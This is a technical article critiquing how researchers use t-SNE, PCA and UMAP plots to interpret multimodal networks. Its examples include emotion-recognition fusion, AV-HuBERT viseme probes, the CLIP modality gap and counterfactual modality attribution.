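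The accuracies for individual classes don't match the plots very well either. When Rizaldy and colleagues evaluated two-dimensional maps of the official test area, HyperPointFormer classified 33.4% of bare earth correctly, against 8.4% for Point Transformer. It also did better on stressed grass, but it was slightly worse on paved parking lots (81.5% against 84.2%) and clearly worse on healthy grass (85.3% against 95.9%). The plots may show a different area, so these results don't directly contradict them, but clearer clusters were a poor guide to which classes HyperPointFormer would classify better on that test.

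Depth is less of a problem when researchers plot the inputs and the output of a simple fusion step. In *Memory Based Fusion for Multi-modal Deep Learning*, Priyasad, Fernando and colleagues (2020) studied a network that recognizes anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech from recordings and transcripts. They plotted 2,048 audio features, 4,800 text features, and two fused versions. The first joined the two vectors end to end, which adds no processing, and the second used a memory of earlier examples. Neither modality alone clearly separated any emotion in the plots, and both fused versions looked better.

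Scale still matters in that comparison. If all 6,848 features varied equally, the text would account for 70% of the average squared distance between two joined vectors because it has more features. Priyasad and colleagues also noticed that outliers in the single-modality plots were gone after fusion, and took this as a sign that combining modalities is important. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE shows outliers poorly and arranges each plot separately. They had also set the axis limits by hand, which cut some outliers out of the text plot.

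In Priyasad and colleagues' ablations, joining the vectors gave 79.2% accuracy, fusing them with the memory gave 80.7%, and applying the memory to each modality separately gave 78.3%. These results support using the memory at the point of fusion. They don't show how much fusion improves on a single modality, because the paper doesn't report the network's accuracy with text or audio alone.

Babaali and Shayaninasab (2024), in *Multi-Modal Emotion Recognition by Text, Speech and Video Using Pretrained Transformers*, do report such figures for nearly the same selection of recordings. Their models were right 67.5% of the time with text, 67.6% with speech, 33.2% with video, and about 75.4% with all three. Their PCA plots showed some separation for text and speech and hardly any for video. They concluded from a plot of the joined vectors that combining the modalities was clearly effective.

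The accuracies support that conclusion for the three modalities combined, but it is doubtful that video contributes. By Priyasad and colleagues' count, 31% of the recordings are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would do almost as well as the video model. Text and speech could account for the entire improvement. Babaali and Shayaninasab didn't test text and speech together without video, and a plot of all three modalities can't replace that test.

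### Plots as confirmation

Researchers outside machine learning also commonly use plots to confirm hypotheses. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contain plots made with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP or related methods. In 46 of them, the researchers compared or interpreted several clusters. Cashman and colleagues found that researchers often used a plot as an "ad-hoc statistical test", taking groups that looked separate as evidence that the underlying data were separable.

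One of their examples is an electronic tongue, which takes electrical measurements of honey. The researchers who built it wanted to know whether the measurements could identify the flowers the honey came from, and they took separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation. The plot can be reasonable evidence here, because a gap in a linear projection of the measurements is also a gap in the measurements. With few samples, though, the separation may not hold for new jars of honey.

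The reverse inference, that classes which overlap in a plot can't be told apart in the data, is less safe. In another paper in the survey, chemists tried to distinguish three species of turmeric by their chemical profiles. PCA didn't clearly separate them, but a method that uses the species labels did. The profiles evidently contained differences that the directions of greatest variation didn't show, although with 42 samples such a method can also find differences due to chance.

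A statistical test specifies in advance what result would count against the hypothesis and how often chance alone would produce a favorable one. A t-SNE plot comes with neither, and the researcher can choose the layer, the perplexity and the starting position after seeing the results. Also, if a trained classifier performs reasonably well, its last hidden layer has to distinguish the classes in some way, whichever modality supplied the information. Separate groups in a plot of that layer are therefore about equally likely under all the competing explanations, so seeing them does little to favor one.

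In many of the papers that Cashman and colleagues reviewed, researchers instead used plots to find a hypothesis, which they then tested by other means. In one study of how a drug affects the brains of flies, researchers used PCA to see which of hundreds of chemical measurements varied most between treated and untreated flies. They noted that the exact differences were hard to interpret from the plots, then measured the level of each molecule and compared the groups statistically.

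## An audio-visual speech model plotted with and without sound

Shihata's three plots differed in both network depth and the modalities they included, so a difference between them could come from either. Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) avoided this problem in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* by plotting the same layers of a speech recognition network with three inputs: video alone, video with clean sound, and video with noisy sound. They concluded that the network groups speech mainly by mouth shape and uses sound to refine those groups.

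### Sounds that look alike on the lips

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the /f/ in "fan" or the /v/ in "van". A viseme is a mouth shape that several phonemes may share. *How to Teach DNNs to Pay Attention to the Visual Modality* (Sterpu, Saam and Harte, 2020) gives the example of /f/ and /v/, which look the same on the lips, although the vocal folds vibrate only for /v/. Conversely, /m/ and /n/ can sound very similar in noise, but the lips are closed at the start of /m/ and open for /n/.

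A network that receives only video should therefore have trouble telling /f/ from /v/, and adding sound should split the viseme into its two phonemes.

Researchers have proposed many lists of visemes, which differ mostly in how they group vowels. Papadopoulos and Harte used one with 13 visemes and a class for silence. The viseme "F" covers /f/ and /v/, "P" covers /b/, /p/ and /m/, and "K" covers seven consonants made in different parts of the mouth. "AH" and "ER" each cover one phoneme.

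### One network, three inputs

The network, AV-HuBERT, first learned from unlabeled videos of people speaking. It turns the picture and the sound at each moment into two vectors and joins them end to end. Transformer layers then process the joined vectors, letting the vector for each moment draw on the rest of the clip. Papadopoulos and Harte used the smaller version, which has 12 transformer layers, all after fusion. It had been further trained on 433 hours of transcribed TED and TEDx talks from a collection called LRS3.

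An alignment program located each phoneme in the test recordings. For each occurrence, Papadopoulos and Harte dropped the first and last third of the video frames and averaged the activation vectors of the rest into one vector of 768 numbers. At 25 frames per second, a sound lasting 120 milliseconds covers three frames, so only the middle one remains. Dropping the outer frames reduces the influence of neighboring sounds but can't remove it, because the Transformer layers have already mixed in information from other moments. For the noisy condition, the researchers added the babble of several voices at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels, which makes the noise about three times as powerful as the speech.

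They plotted 500 random occurrences of each viseme at a perplexity of 30, starting from a PCA layout. They used cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) instead of Euclidean distance because Euclidean distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. Cosine distances also become nearly equal. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

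Papadopoulos and Harte ran t-SNE three times and chose plots that had a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, had high trustworthiness and looked appealing. Low divergence is a sound criterion for choosing among runs on the same input. Van der Maaten recommends it in his answers to common questions about t-SNE, but notes that the values are comparable only for the same data and perplexity, so they can't be used to rank the three inputs. Choosing plots by their looks is riskier because it may favor those with the tidiest clusters.

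Trustworthiness measures how far the neighbors in a plot are from being neighbors in the data. For $n$ points and neighborhoods of size $k$, it is

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \left(r(i,j) - k\right)$$

where $U_k(i)$ contains the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the plot but not in the data, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among $i$'s neighbors in the data. A high value can be less reassuring than it sounds. With 7,000 points and $k = 30$, a plot could replace all 30 true neighbors of every point with others whose average rank is 100, and its trustworthiness would still be about 0.99. Papadopoulos and Harte don't report the values for their plots.

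### What the plots show

With all three inputs, the early layers mostly formed large, spread-out clusters, and the vowels were more dispersed than the consonants. After layer 8, the clusters became more compact and intertwined, and finer groups that matched phonemes appeared within them.

The published plots show layer 11, the last layer before the decoder that produces the text. With video alone, the visemes "F" and "W" and the vowel visemes "AA", "AO" and "UH" formed well-defined clusters. "K" was poorly clustered. With clean sound, the clusters were more distinct, and "F" split into smaller clusters that matched its phonemes. Papadopoulos and Harte describe the noisy condition as intermediate but don't show its plot.

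Papadopoulos and Harte describe "F" as a single broad cluster with video alone, but elsewhere they say that the same plot separates its phonemes. Some separation without sound is plausible, because the network can use context. The lips don't distinguish /v/ from /f/, but the surrounding mouth movements may show that the word is "have".

The paper's other main example, the viseme "ER", contains only one phoneme, so it can't show phonemes separating. It still formed several well-defined clusters with clean sound. Those clusters might reflect different words, neighboring sounds or speakers, and coloring the dots by each in turn would help determine which.

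The consonants tended to lie on the right of the plots and the vowels on the left. Cashman and colleagues found that 34 of the 71 papers they examined read meaning into regions of a plot. But the arrangement here may be left over from the PCA layout that t-SNE started from, so its recurrence across layers is weak evidence of anything the network learned.

### What the probes confirm

Papadopoulos and Harte also trained probes to identify the viseme from each layer's activation vectors. Each probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it was nonlinear and could recognize a viseme even if its examples formed several separate groups.

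| Input | Plot of layer 11 | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| video only | broader, more entangled clusters | 69.45% |
| video and noisy sound | intermediate | 84.82% |
| video and clean sound | most distinct clusters | 93.3% |

The three inputs rank in the same order in the plots and in the probe results, and the two are also consistent for some individual visemes. Because some visemes are much more frequent than others, Papadopoulos and Harte calculated an F1 score for each one. "K" was poorly clustered with video alone, and adding clean sound raised its score by 0.342. "F" gained the least from sound, an average of 0.06.

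The researchers had expected sound to help least with visemes that formed well-defined clusters in the video-only plot. This held for "F" but not for "UH", which formed a distinct cluster with video alone but, they report, still gained a lot from sound in the probe. The largest gain they report was 0.405, for "ER". They attribute it to the rarity of "ER", which has 739 examples in the test set, compared with 6,100 for "K".

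Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth and peaked in the last layer, even though the points in the plots became more intertwined after layer 8. A reader who relied on the plots might have picked an earlier layer as the best one for reading off visemes. Hoyt and Owen's probes likewise separated classes that looked mixed in the plots.

The probes don't test the claim that sound splits visemes into phonemes. Their labels were visemes, so a probe could score 100% without distinguishing /f/ from /v/. The higher accuracy shows only that sound helps identify the viseme. Testing the claim requires training a probe with phoneme labels on the occurrences of a single viseme and comparing its accuracy across the three inputs.

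Other researchers have used phoneme labels with related networks. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) describes probes at every Transformer layer of HuBERT, an audio-only relative of AV-HuBERT, using recordings of 630 speakers with hand-labelled phonemes. In *The role of audio-visual integration in the time course of phonetic encoding*, Wang, Liu and Bell (2025) used linear classifiers to compare AV-HuBERT with HuBERT. Lip movements can precede the sound by 100 to 300 milliseconds, but phoneme information became available only about 20 milliseconds earlier in AV-HuBERT than in HuBERT. Wang and colleagues think even this small lead probably comes from AV-HuBERT's coarser time steps and the way it joins the features. They compared two networks, so their study doesn't show what removing the sound does to one layer.

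### The advantage of a fixed layer

The probes give good evidence that sound makes visemes easier to identify at layer 11. Extra processing can't explain the differences between the three conditions, because layer 11 has the same weights and the same number of layers before it in each.

Some of the drop with video alone may come from unfamiliar input rather than from losing information about the phonemes. AV-HuBERT's first stage of training hid parts of the sound and the picture independently, so missing sound isn't entirely new to it, but the version in the study was later trained to recognize speech from both. Playing the sound of a different clip would help to distinguish these explanations, since the network would still receive speech that didn't match the lips.

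The study also has no audio-only condition, which makes it hard to judge the claim that the clustering is mainly visual. Phonemes that share a viseme often sound alike. The viseme "CH", for example, covers /ch/, /jh/, /sh/ and /zh/, and a network trained only on audio might also group them. If the viseme clusters were just as clear with sound alone, mouth shape would be a doubtful explanation for them.

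Neither the plots nor the probes show how much the network's transcriptions depend on the viseme information in its layers. In a follow-up, *VisG AV-HuBERT*, Papadopoulos, Jain and Harte (2026) trained the network to predict visemes as well as transcribe speech. In their headline test, another voice talked over the speaker at ten times the power, and the share of words that the larger version of AV-HuBERT got wrong fell from 13.59% to 6.60%. But they had also trained the new network with more frequent and louder noise. Their supplement gives results for the original network trained with the same noise. The averages in the table cover four kinds of noise, all at ten times the power of the speech.

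| Training | Large network, one other voice | Large network, average | Small network, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 13.59% | 15.9% | 22.3% |
| more noise | 6.29% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| more noise and viseme task | 6.60% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

The extra noise in training accounts for the whole headline gain. On average, the viseme task helped the large network slightly and made the small one slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the improvements come from both the training settings and the viseme task. Evidently, a layer can contain viseme information even when adding more of it doesn't improve the transcriptions.

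### Checking whether "CH" and "T" are close

Papadopoulos and Harte report that "CH" and "T" lie near each other across layers, and take this as a sign that the network captures a relationship between them. This is plausible, since /sh/ and /s/ are similar sounds, but Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE as suitable for finding clusters and unsuitable for judging the distances between them or how well classes are separated. t-SNE also arranges each plot separately, so positions and gaps can't be compared between the video-only plot and the one with clean sound. Even the more distinct clusters don't show how much the separation grew, because strongly and weakly separated data can produce the same plot, as Bergam and colleagues proved.

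One way to answer the question directly is to average the activation vectors of each viseme and measure the distances between the averages. The 13 visemes other than silence form 78 pairs, and "CH" and "T" should be among the closest. To compare the results with and without sound, each distance should be divided by the typical spread within the two visemes, because sound may change the overall scale of the vectors.

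Even if two visemes were identical, the averages of their samples would differ by chance. With 500 examples of each viseme and a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 768 numbers, the averages would lie about 1.75 apart. Shuffling the viseme labels many times shows how large this chance distance is in the real data.

Averages can also hide how the examples are arranged. "T" covers six phonemes, so its average may fall between several groups, where there are hardly any examples. Neighbor purity avoids this problem. For each "CH" example, one finds the 30 nearest activation vectors and counts how many belong to "CH" and to each of the other visemes. With 14 classes of 500 examples, about 7% of the neighbors would be "T" by chance. If the actual figure were 25% and no other viseme exceeded 8%, "CH" and "T" would be close in the layer itself.

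The same count can test whether adding sound splits "F". If 300 of its 500 examples were /f/ and 200 were /v/, about 52% of an example's neighbors within "F" would share its phoneme by chance. The share should stay near that level with video alone and rise when sound is added. Using the same 500 examples in every condition removes differences due to sampling. Leaving out neighbors from the same speaker or word would also help, since these can be close for reasons unrelated to the phoneme.

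Repeated t-SNE runs are a further check on the published pictures. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* recommends looking at several perplexities, and the runs should start from different random layouts instead of the same PCA layout. If "T" is the nearest cluster to "CH" in only some of the plots, the closeness is an artifact of the layout. If it is nearest in all of them, the closeness could still be a distortion that every run shares, so the conclusion should rest on the measurements of the activation vectors.

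There is also a statistical test for comparing t-SNE plots, which Babraham Institute's *What is a t-SNE?* describes for single-cell data. It calculates a divergence for each point in a plot and tests whether two plots have the same distribution of these values. Applied to the speech network, the test could show that the plots with and without sound differ, but not that phonemes are better separated in one of them.

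## Image and text embeddings that separate by modality in CLIP

AV-HuBERT joins picture and sound into one vector for each moment, so a single dot in its plots can reflect both. CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, embeds images and captions separately, using two encoders whose outputs have the same number of coordinates, often 512. The model scales every embedding to length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere, and the cosine similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product of their embeddings.

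OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption. Half of the training loss is

$$L_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the other half is the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption among all $N$ captions. The temperature $\tau$ determines how sharply that probability reacts to differences in similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ in training and ends at 0.01, where a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 148 times as probable as another.

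CLIP can then classify photographs into classes it was never specifically trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. They write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption closest to the photograph.

### Two groups instead of matched pairs

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots CLIP's image and caption embeddings with UMAP. All the images fall in one group and all the captions in another, with lines joining matching pairs across the empty space, although one would expect each image to be next to its caption. The paper reports the same split in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. The dots are the final outputs of CLIP's two encoders, which share no hidden layer.

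UMAP can exaggerate separation, so the plot alone was weak evidence. Liang and colleagues repeated it with singular value decomposition (SVD), a linear projection closely related to PCA, and the groups were still apart, so the gap exists in the embeddings themselves. They then measured the gap without any plot, as the difference between the two average embeddings:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

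This vector had a length of 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO collection. Two points on the sphere can be at most 2 apart.

### Narrow cones in untrained networks

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to what they call the cone effect, the tendency of a network's outputs to point in similar directions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero. Across all pairs of the 5,000 inputs, the average similarity was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. With random weights, the averages were higher, at 0.72 and 0.67, and the average for an untrained ResNet was 0.99.

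The main cause of the cone effect is the nonlinear step in each layer. A common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves every vector in the same corner of the space. If two inputs at right angles pass through a very wide random ReLU layer without bias terms, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.32. It reaches about 0.49 after a second such layer and 0.60 after a third. Liang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a layer makes two vectors more similar with high probability. In their experiments, networks without a nonlinear step showed hardly any cone effect.

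The direction of the cone depends on the network's random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialized the same network 25 times and ran it on the same data, the embeddings formed 25 separate groups in UMAP and distinct cones in PCA. CLIP's two encoders have different random weights, so its image and caption embeddings start out in different places. This would happen even if the encoders had the same architecture and received the same photographs.

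### Why training leaves the gap open

A simple model shows why the loss hardly penalizes a gap. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 0.41 for every image and −0.41 for every caption, and the other coordinates describe the content. The two averages are then 0.82 apart. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of the content alone, the similarity of an image and a caption is

$$x \cdot y = 0.832\,c - 0.168$$

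The −0.168 is the same for every caption, so it cancels in the loss, just as the constant in Bergam and colleagues' impostor cancels in t-SNE's affinities. A matching caption has $c = 1$, so it still ranks first for its image. But the similarity of two images is $0.832\,c + 0.168$, so an image is closer to any other image with $c$ above about 0.6 than to its own caption. A neighbor-based plot can therefore easily show separate clusters of images and captions, even though every image is matched to the correct caption.

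In this model, a gap of this size also multiplies all differences in similarity by 0.832, and a wider gap shrinks them more. At a low temperature, this shrinking can reduce the loss if the network makes mistakes. For two captions whose similarities differ by 0.05, halving the difference at $\tau = 0.01$ lowers the loss by about 2.43 when the wrong caption is ahead and raises it by only 0.07 when the right one is. Halving therefore lowers the average loss once about 3% of such comparisons are wrong, whereas at $\tau = 1$ almost half would have to be wrong.

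Liang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They moved all of CLIP's image and caption embeddings toward each other along the gap and rescaled them to length 1. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. In a small simulation with six pairs, two of them mismatched, closing the gap raised the loss until they corrected the mismatch. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 closed the gap or greatly reduced it.

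### The dispute over the cause

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to both the loss and the cones that the embeddings occupy at initialization. To separate the two causes, they trained CLIP from scratch on MSCOCO twice, once with the usual random initialization and once after rotating the caption embeddings onto the image embeddings. The second model started with almost no gap but developed one 57% as wide as the first model's.

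Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the contrastive loss alone is enough to produce the gap, and that "contrastive gap" is a better name. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, moved the two sets of embeddings together before training, and paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself. After 1,200 epochs, the loss was zero, and a linear probe could identify with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding.

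The probe makes this gap look more serious than it is. The averages were only 0.06 apart. That figure may be a squared distance, because Fahim and colleagues' formula squares it, although the range they give, 0 to 2, fits an unsquared distance. Even if so, the distance is about 0.24, far below CLIP's 0.82. Their experiment shows that a gap can form without different modalities, but it doesn't explain the size of CLIP's gap.

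Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a stricter version. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of handwritten digits. Each pair was two copies of one image, randomly rotated, cropped and otherwise altered. A wide gap opened at a temperature of 0.01, but there was hardly any gap above about 0.09.

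| Experiment | Inputs to the two encoders | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, usual start | photographs and captions | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues, aligned start | photographs and captions | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | altered copies of digits | about 0 | 0.75 |
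| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | altered copies of digits | about 0 | 0.07 |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but matching errors could explain much of the pattern. Fahim and colleagues' network matched identical photographs until no errors were left, so shrinking the differences in similarity offered no benefit. Altered digits and real captions are harder to match. Mager and colleagues propose much the same mechanism. They also hypothesized that the gap results from the loss "rather than" from factors such as temperature, but their own results show that it depends on both the loss and temperature.

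Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, give the starting position a larger role. They prove that if the embeddings begin as two tight, distant clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. Once all images share one value in that direction and all captions share another, the loss's attractive and repulsive forces cancel along it, provided that the matching probabilities are balanced across images and captions. Training then aligns the pairs in every other direction and leaves the gap unchanged. In 50 random initializations of CLIP, the distance between the modalities was much larger than the spread within them, as the proof assumes.

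This theorem explains how a gap survives, and it is compatible with Mager and colleagues' experiment, which shows how a gap can arise where there was none. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) surveys proposed causes and reports that other researchers attribute the gap to the data, because a caption leaves out much of what an image contains. This missing information may widen the gap, but the experiments with two image encoders show that a gap can occur without it.

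### What happens when the gap closes

A wide gap between image and text embeddings doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP matches images and text poorly. Liang and colleagues moved the embeddings along the gap and found that the best distance depended on the task. Widening the gap raised zero-shot accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while narrowing it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 67.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The improved accuracies are the best from many distances tried, so some improvement was likely even by chance.

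Chowers and colleagues moved the caption embeddings in a direction perpendicular to the differences among them. This changes the squared distance from an image to every caption by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. In their tests, accuracy didn't change, but random noise in the embeddings became less likely to change the models' answers.

An ordinary shift can change the answers, as Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain. If $v$ is the direction of the gap and $\beta$ the images' average position along it, removing that average from an image $x$ changes its similarity to the caption $t_c$ of class $c$ to

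$$(x - \beta v)\cdot t_c = x \cdot t_c - \beta\,(v \cdot t_c)$$

Class captions have different positions along $v$, so the last term makes the shift favor some classes over others. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, the shift changed 27% of the predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. The same shift improved search when images and captions were ranked in one list, because the gap had been sorting them by type. Subtracting each modality's complete average instead of its position along $v$ raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points.

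The size of the gap between image and text embeddings is a poor measure of a model's quality. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO in several ways, including with a remedy proposed by Fahim and colleagues. That remedy trains embeddings to spread evenly over the sphere and matching pairs to be close. Mager and colleagues' own remedy, xNCE, takes some of the mismatched examples from the same modality, so moving the modalities apart doesn't lower the loss as easily.

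| Fine-tuning | Gap | Object probe, average precision | ImageNet, zero-shot | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 18.2% | 51.9% | 75.8% |
| usual loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 70.5% | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| Fahim and colleagues' remedy | 0.12 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 17.9% | 54.0% | 75.8% |

The object probe predicts which objects are in a photograph from the photograph's embedding. The high-temperature model has almost no gap and the best probe result, yet it is by far the worst at zero-shot classification. The two remedies leave equally wide gaps but differ by ten points on ImageNet. Fahim and colleagues had reported better zero-shot accuracy with their remedy, but they used embeddings of 32 to 128 dimensions and a newly initialized final layer. Their accuracy on ImageNet was only about 15%.

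Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that a simple linear correction steadily narrows the gap, but accuracy eventually falls. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, but zero-shot performance doesn't follow the same pattern.

### Mistaking input type for class

The gap can mislead anyone who colors a plot of a shared embedding space by class. Suppose a moderator's dataset contains 1,000 photographs, 900 of them harmless, and 1,000 written posts, 900 of them harmful. Even if the embeddings held no information about harm, the plot could show two islands, each 90% one color. The model would appear to have learned to recognize harmful content, but the islands would only separate photographs from text.

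Coloring the dots by modality would expose the mistake. A linear probe alone would not, because it could also reach 90% accuracy by detecting the modality. Testing the probe on photographs and posts separately, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in each, would reveal this, because a probe that only detects the modality would get 50%.

PCA plots have the same problem. Across 23 combinations of models and datasets, Sharma and Saxena found that the first principal component of the pooled image and caption embeddings accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. The horizontal axis of such a plot therefore mostly separates images from captions, and class differences have to appear on other axes.

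The absence of class islands also doesn't show that the embeddings lack class information. In Mager and colleagues' digit experiment at a temperature of 0.01, UMAP separated the outputs of the two encoders, although both had received the same kind of image. This was the most conspicuous division in the plot and was unrelated to the ten digit classes, but a probe could still identify the digit from the embeddings 92.2% of the time.

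A reader also can't tell from the plot how wide the gap is. In the simple model above, suppose every image has at least 30 others whose content has a similarity of 0.9 or more. Each image then has the same 30 nearest neighbors, all of them images, at gaps of 0.5, 0.82 and 1.2, so UMAP would start from the same neighbor graph in all three cases. The accuracy of a probe for modality is also a poor measure of the gap, because it can be close to 100% even when the gap is small. It was 100% in Fahim and colleagues' experiment, where the gap was tiny, and 99.98% in Mager and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP, where the gap was 0.88. A better measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, compared with the spread within each modality.

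### Inside models that process both modalities together

Unlike CLIP, many newer vision-language models have hidden layers that contain both modalities. An image encoder turns the picture into hundreds of vectors, called image tokens, and a language model processes them together with vectors for the words. Researchers can follow both kinds of vector from layer to layer.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, compared image tokens between neighboring layers of PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers, using 100 to 200 images. The tokens hardly changed direction from layer to layer in the first ten layers. The similarity between neighboring layers then declined, to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Replacing late activation vectors (layers 15 to 17) with early ones (layers 2 to 4) changed the model's output very little for image tokens (Kullback-Leibler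 divergence of 0.20) but greatly for text tokens (34.23).

The replacement test can't establish Shanbhag and colleagues' conclusion that image representations undergo little or no transformation. The model produces its answer at a text position, so overwriting the text tokens there destroys the answer directly, whereas overwriting image tokens in the last layers affects the answer only if later steps still use them. A low divergence may mean that the model has already used the image. A cosine similarity of 0.91 also corresponds to a turn of about 24 degrees in a single layer, and the paper's measurements show that the updates to both kinds of token grow steeply in the last three layers.

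The way an image enters the language model also affects such measurements. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs trained on the same data. One places image tokens in the input sequence, and the other two supply image features separately at each layer. The paper compares layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same internal pattern of similarities, regardless of rotation or overall scale. Image tokens in the input sequence changed smoothly with depth, mostly in the later layers, while text tokens changed most in the early ones. In the other two designs, the image features changed abruptly between layers. Each layer in those designs receives its own projection of the encoder's output, so a series of plots would not show one representation developing.

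Researchers disagree about how deep in a network images and text align. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared separate vision and language models by predicting one model's activation vectors from the other's. Predictions were poor in the earliest layers and improved through the middle and later ones. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) challenges the view that alignment emerges mainly in middle and late layers, and calls some of the earlier evidence for that view coarse-grained.

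Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "alignment". In the simple model with a gap of 0.82, a linear formula predicts each image's embedding exactly from its caption's, since only the first coordinate differs. CKA between the matched images and captions is also perfect, because it subtracts the averages first. The modalities are fully aligned by those measures, yet a linear probe separates them without error and a plot can show two separate clusters. A layer-by-layer comparison needs to measure both the distance between the modalities and how well their contents match, because either can change with depth while the other stays the same.

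## Measuring which modality a classifier relied on

A medical classifier receives a chest X-ray and a written report. The report rules out a collapsed lung, but the classifier predicts one anyway because of a tube in the image. A plot of its hidden layers would not show whether the image or the report decided the answer. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), which looks for a small change to the image and text that alters the prediction, then undoes the change in each modality separately. CMA attributed 86.8% of the X-ray prediction to the image, 12% to the report and 1.2% to the interaction between them. Removing the tube-related cue changed the prediction to fluid around the lung.

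### Four scores from one classifier

Suppose a classifier's score for its answer is 0 with neither modality, 1 with only the image, 2 with only the text and 5 with both. If $v(S)$ is the score with the modalities in $S$, the main effects of image and text are

$$\Phi_I = v(\{I\}) - v(\emptyset) = 1, \qquad \Phi_T = v(\{T\}) - v(\emptyset) = 2$$

and the interaction is what they leave unexplained:

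$$\Phi_{IT} = v(\{I,T\}) - v(\{I\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\emptyset) = 5 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 2$$

A Shapley value divides the interaction between the modalities. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to share the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For $n$ players, with $N$ the set of all of them, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

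The bracket is what $i$ adds to the players already present, and the fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly those players come before $i$. With two modalities there are two orders. The image adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the text, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The text adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after the image, so its value is 3.

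| Way of counting | Image | Text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the modality to neither | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Remove the modality from the full input | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The rows differ only in how they treat the interaction of 2. Adding a modality by itself leaves the interaction out, and removing one from the full input counts the whole interaction for each modality. The Shapley value gives each modality half, so only the Shapley values add up to the actual score.

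CMA reports the two main effects and the interaction as separate numbers. In the earlier example of four items with text and audio, the output depended only on the text, so the audio's main effect and the interaction would both be zero, whatever the t-SNE plot looked like.

### Finding a counterfactual reference

"Neither modality" needs a definition, because most classifiers require some image and some text. CMA uses a counterfactual reference, an edited version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different class. The editing starts with two generative models, trained independently of each other and of the classifier. One is an image diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture, or to a window within it, and then removes the noise, producing a slightly different picture. The other is a text model, which hides whole lines of a record or whole sentences of a report and fills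 the gaps with lines or sentences from the training texts.

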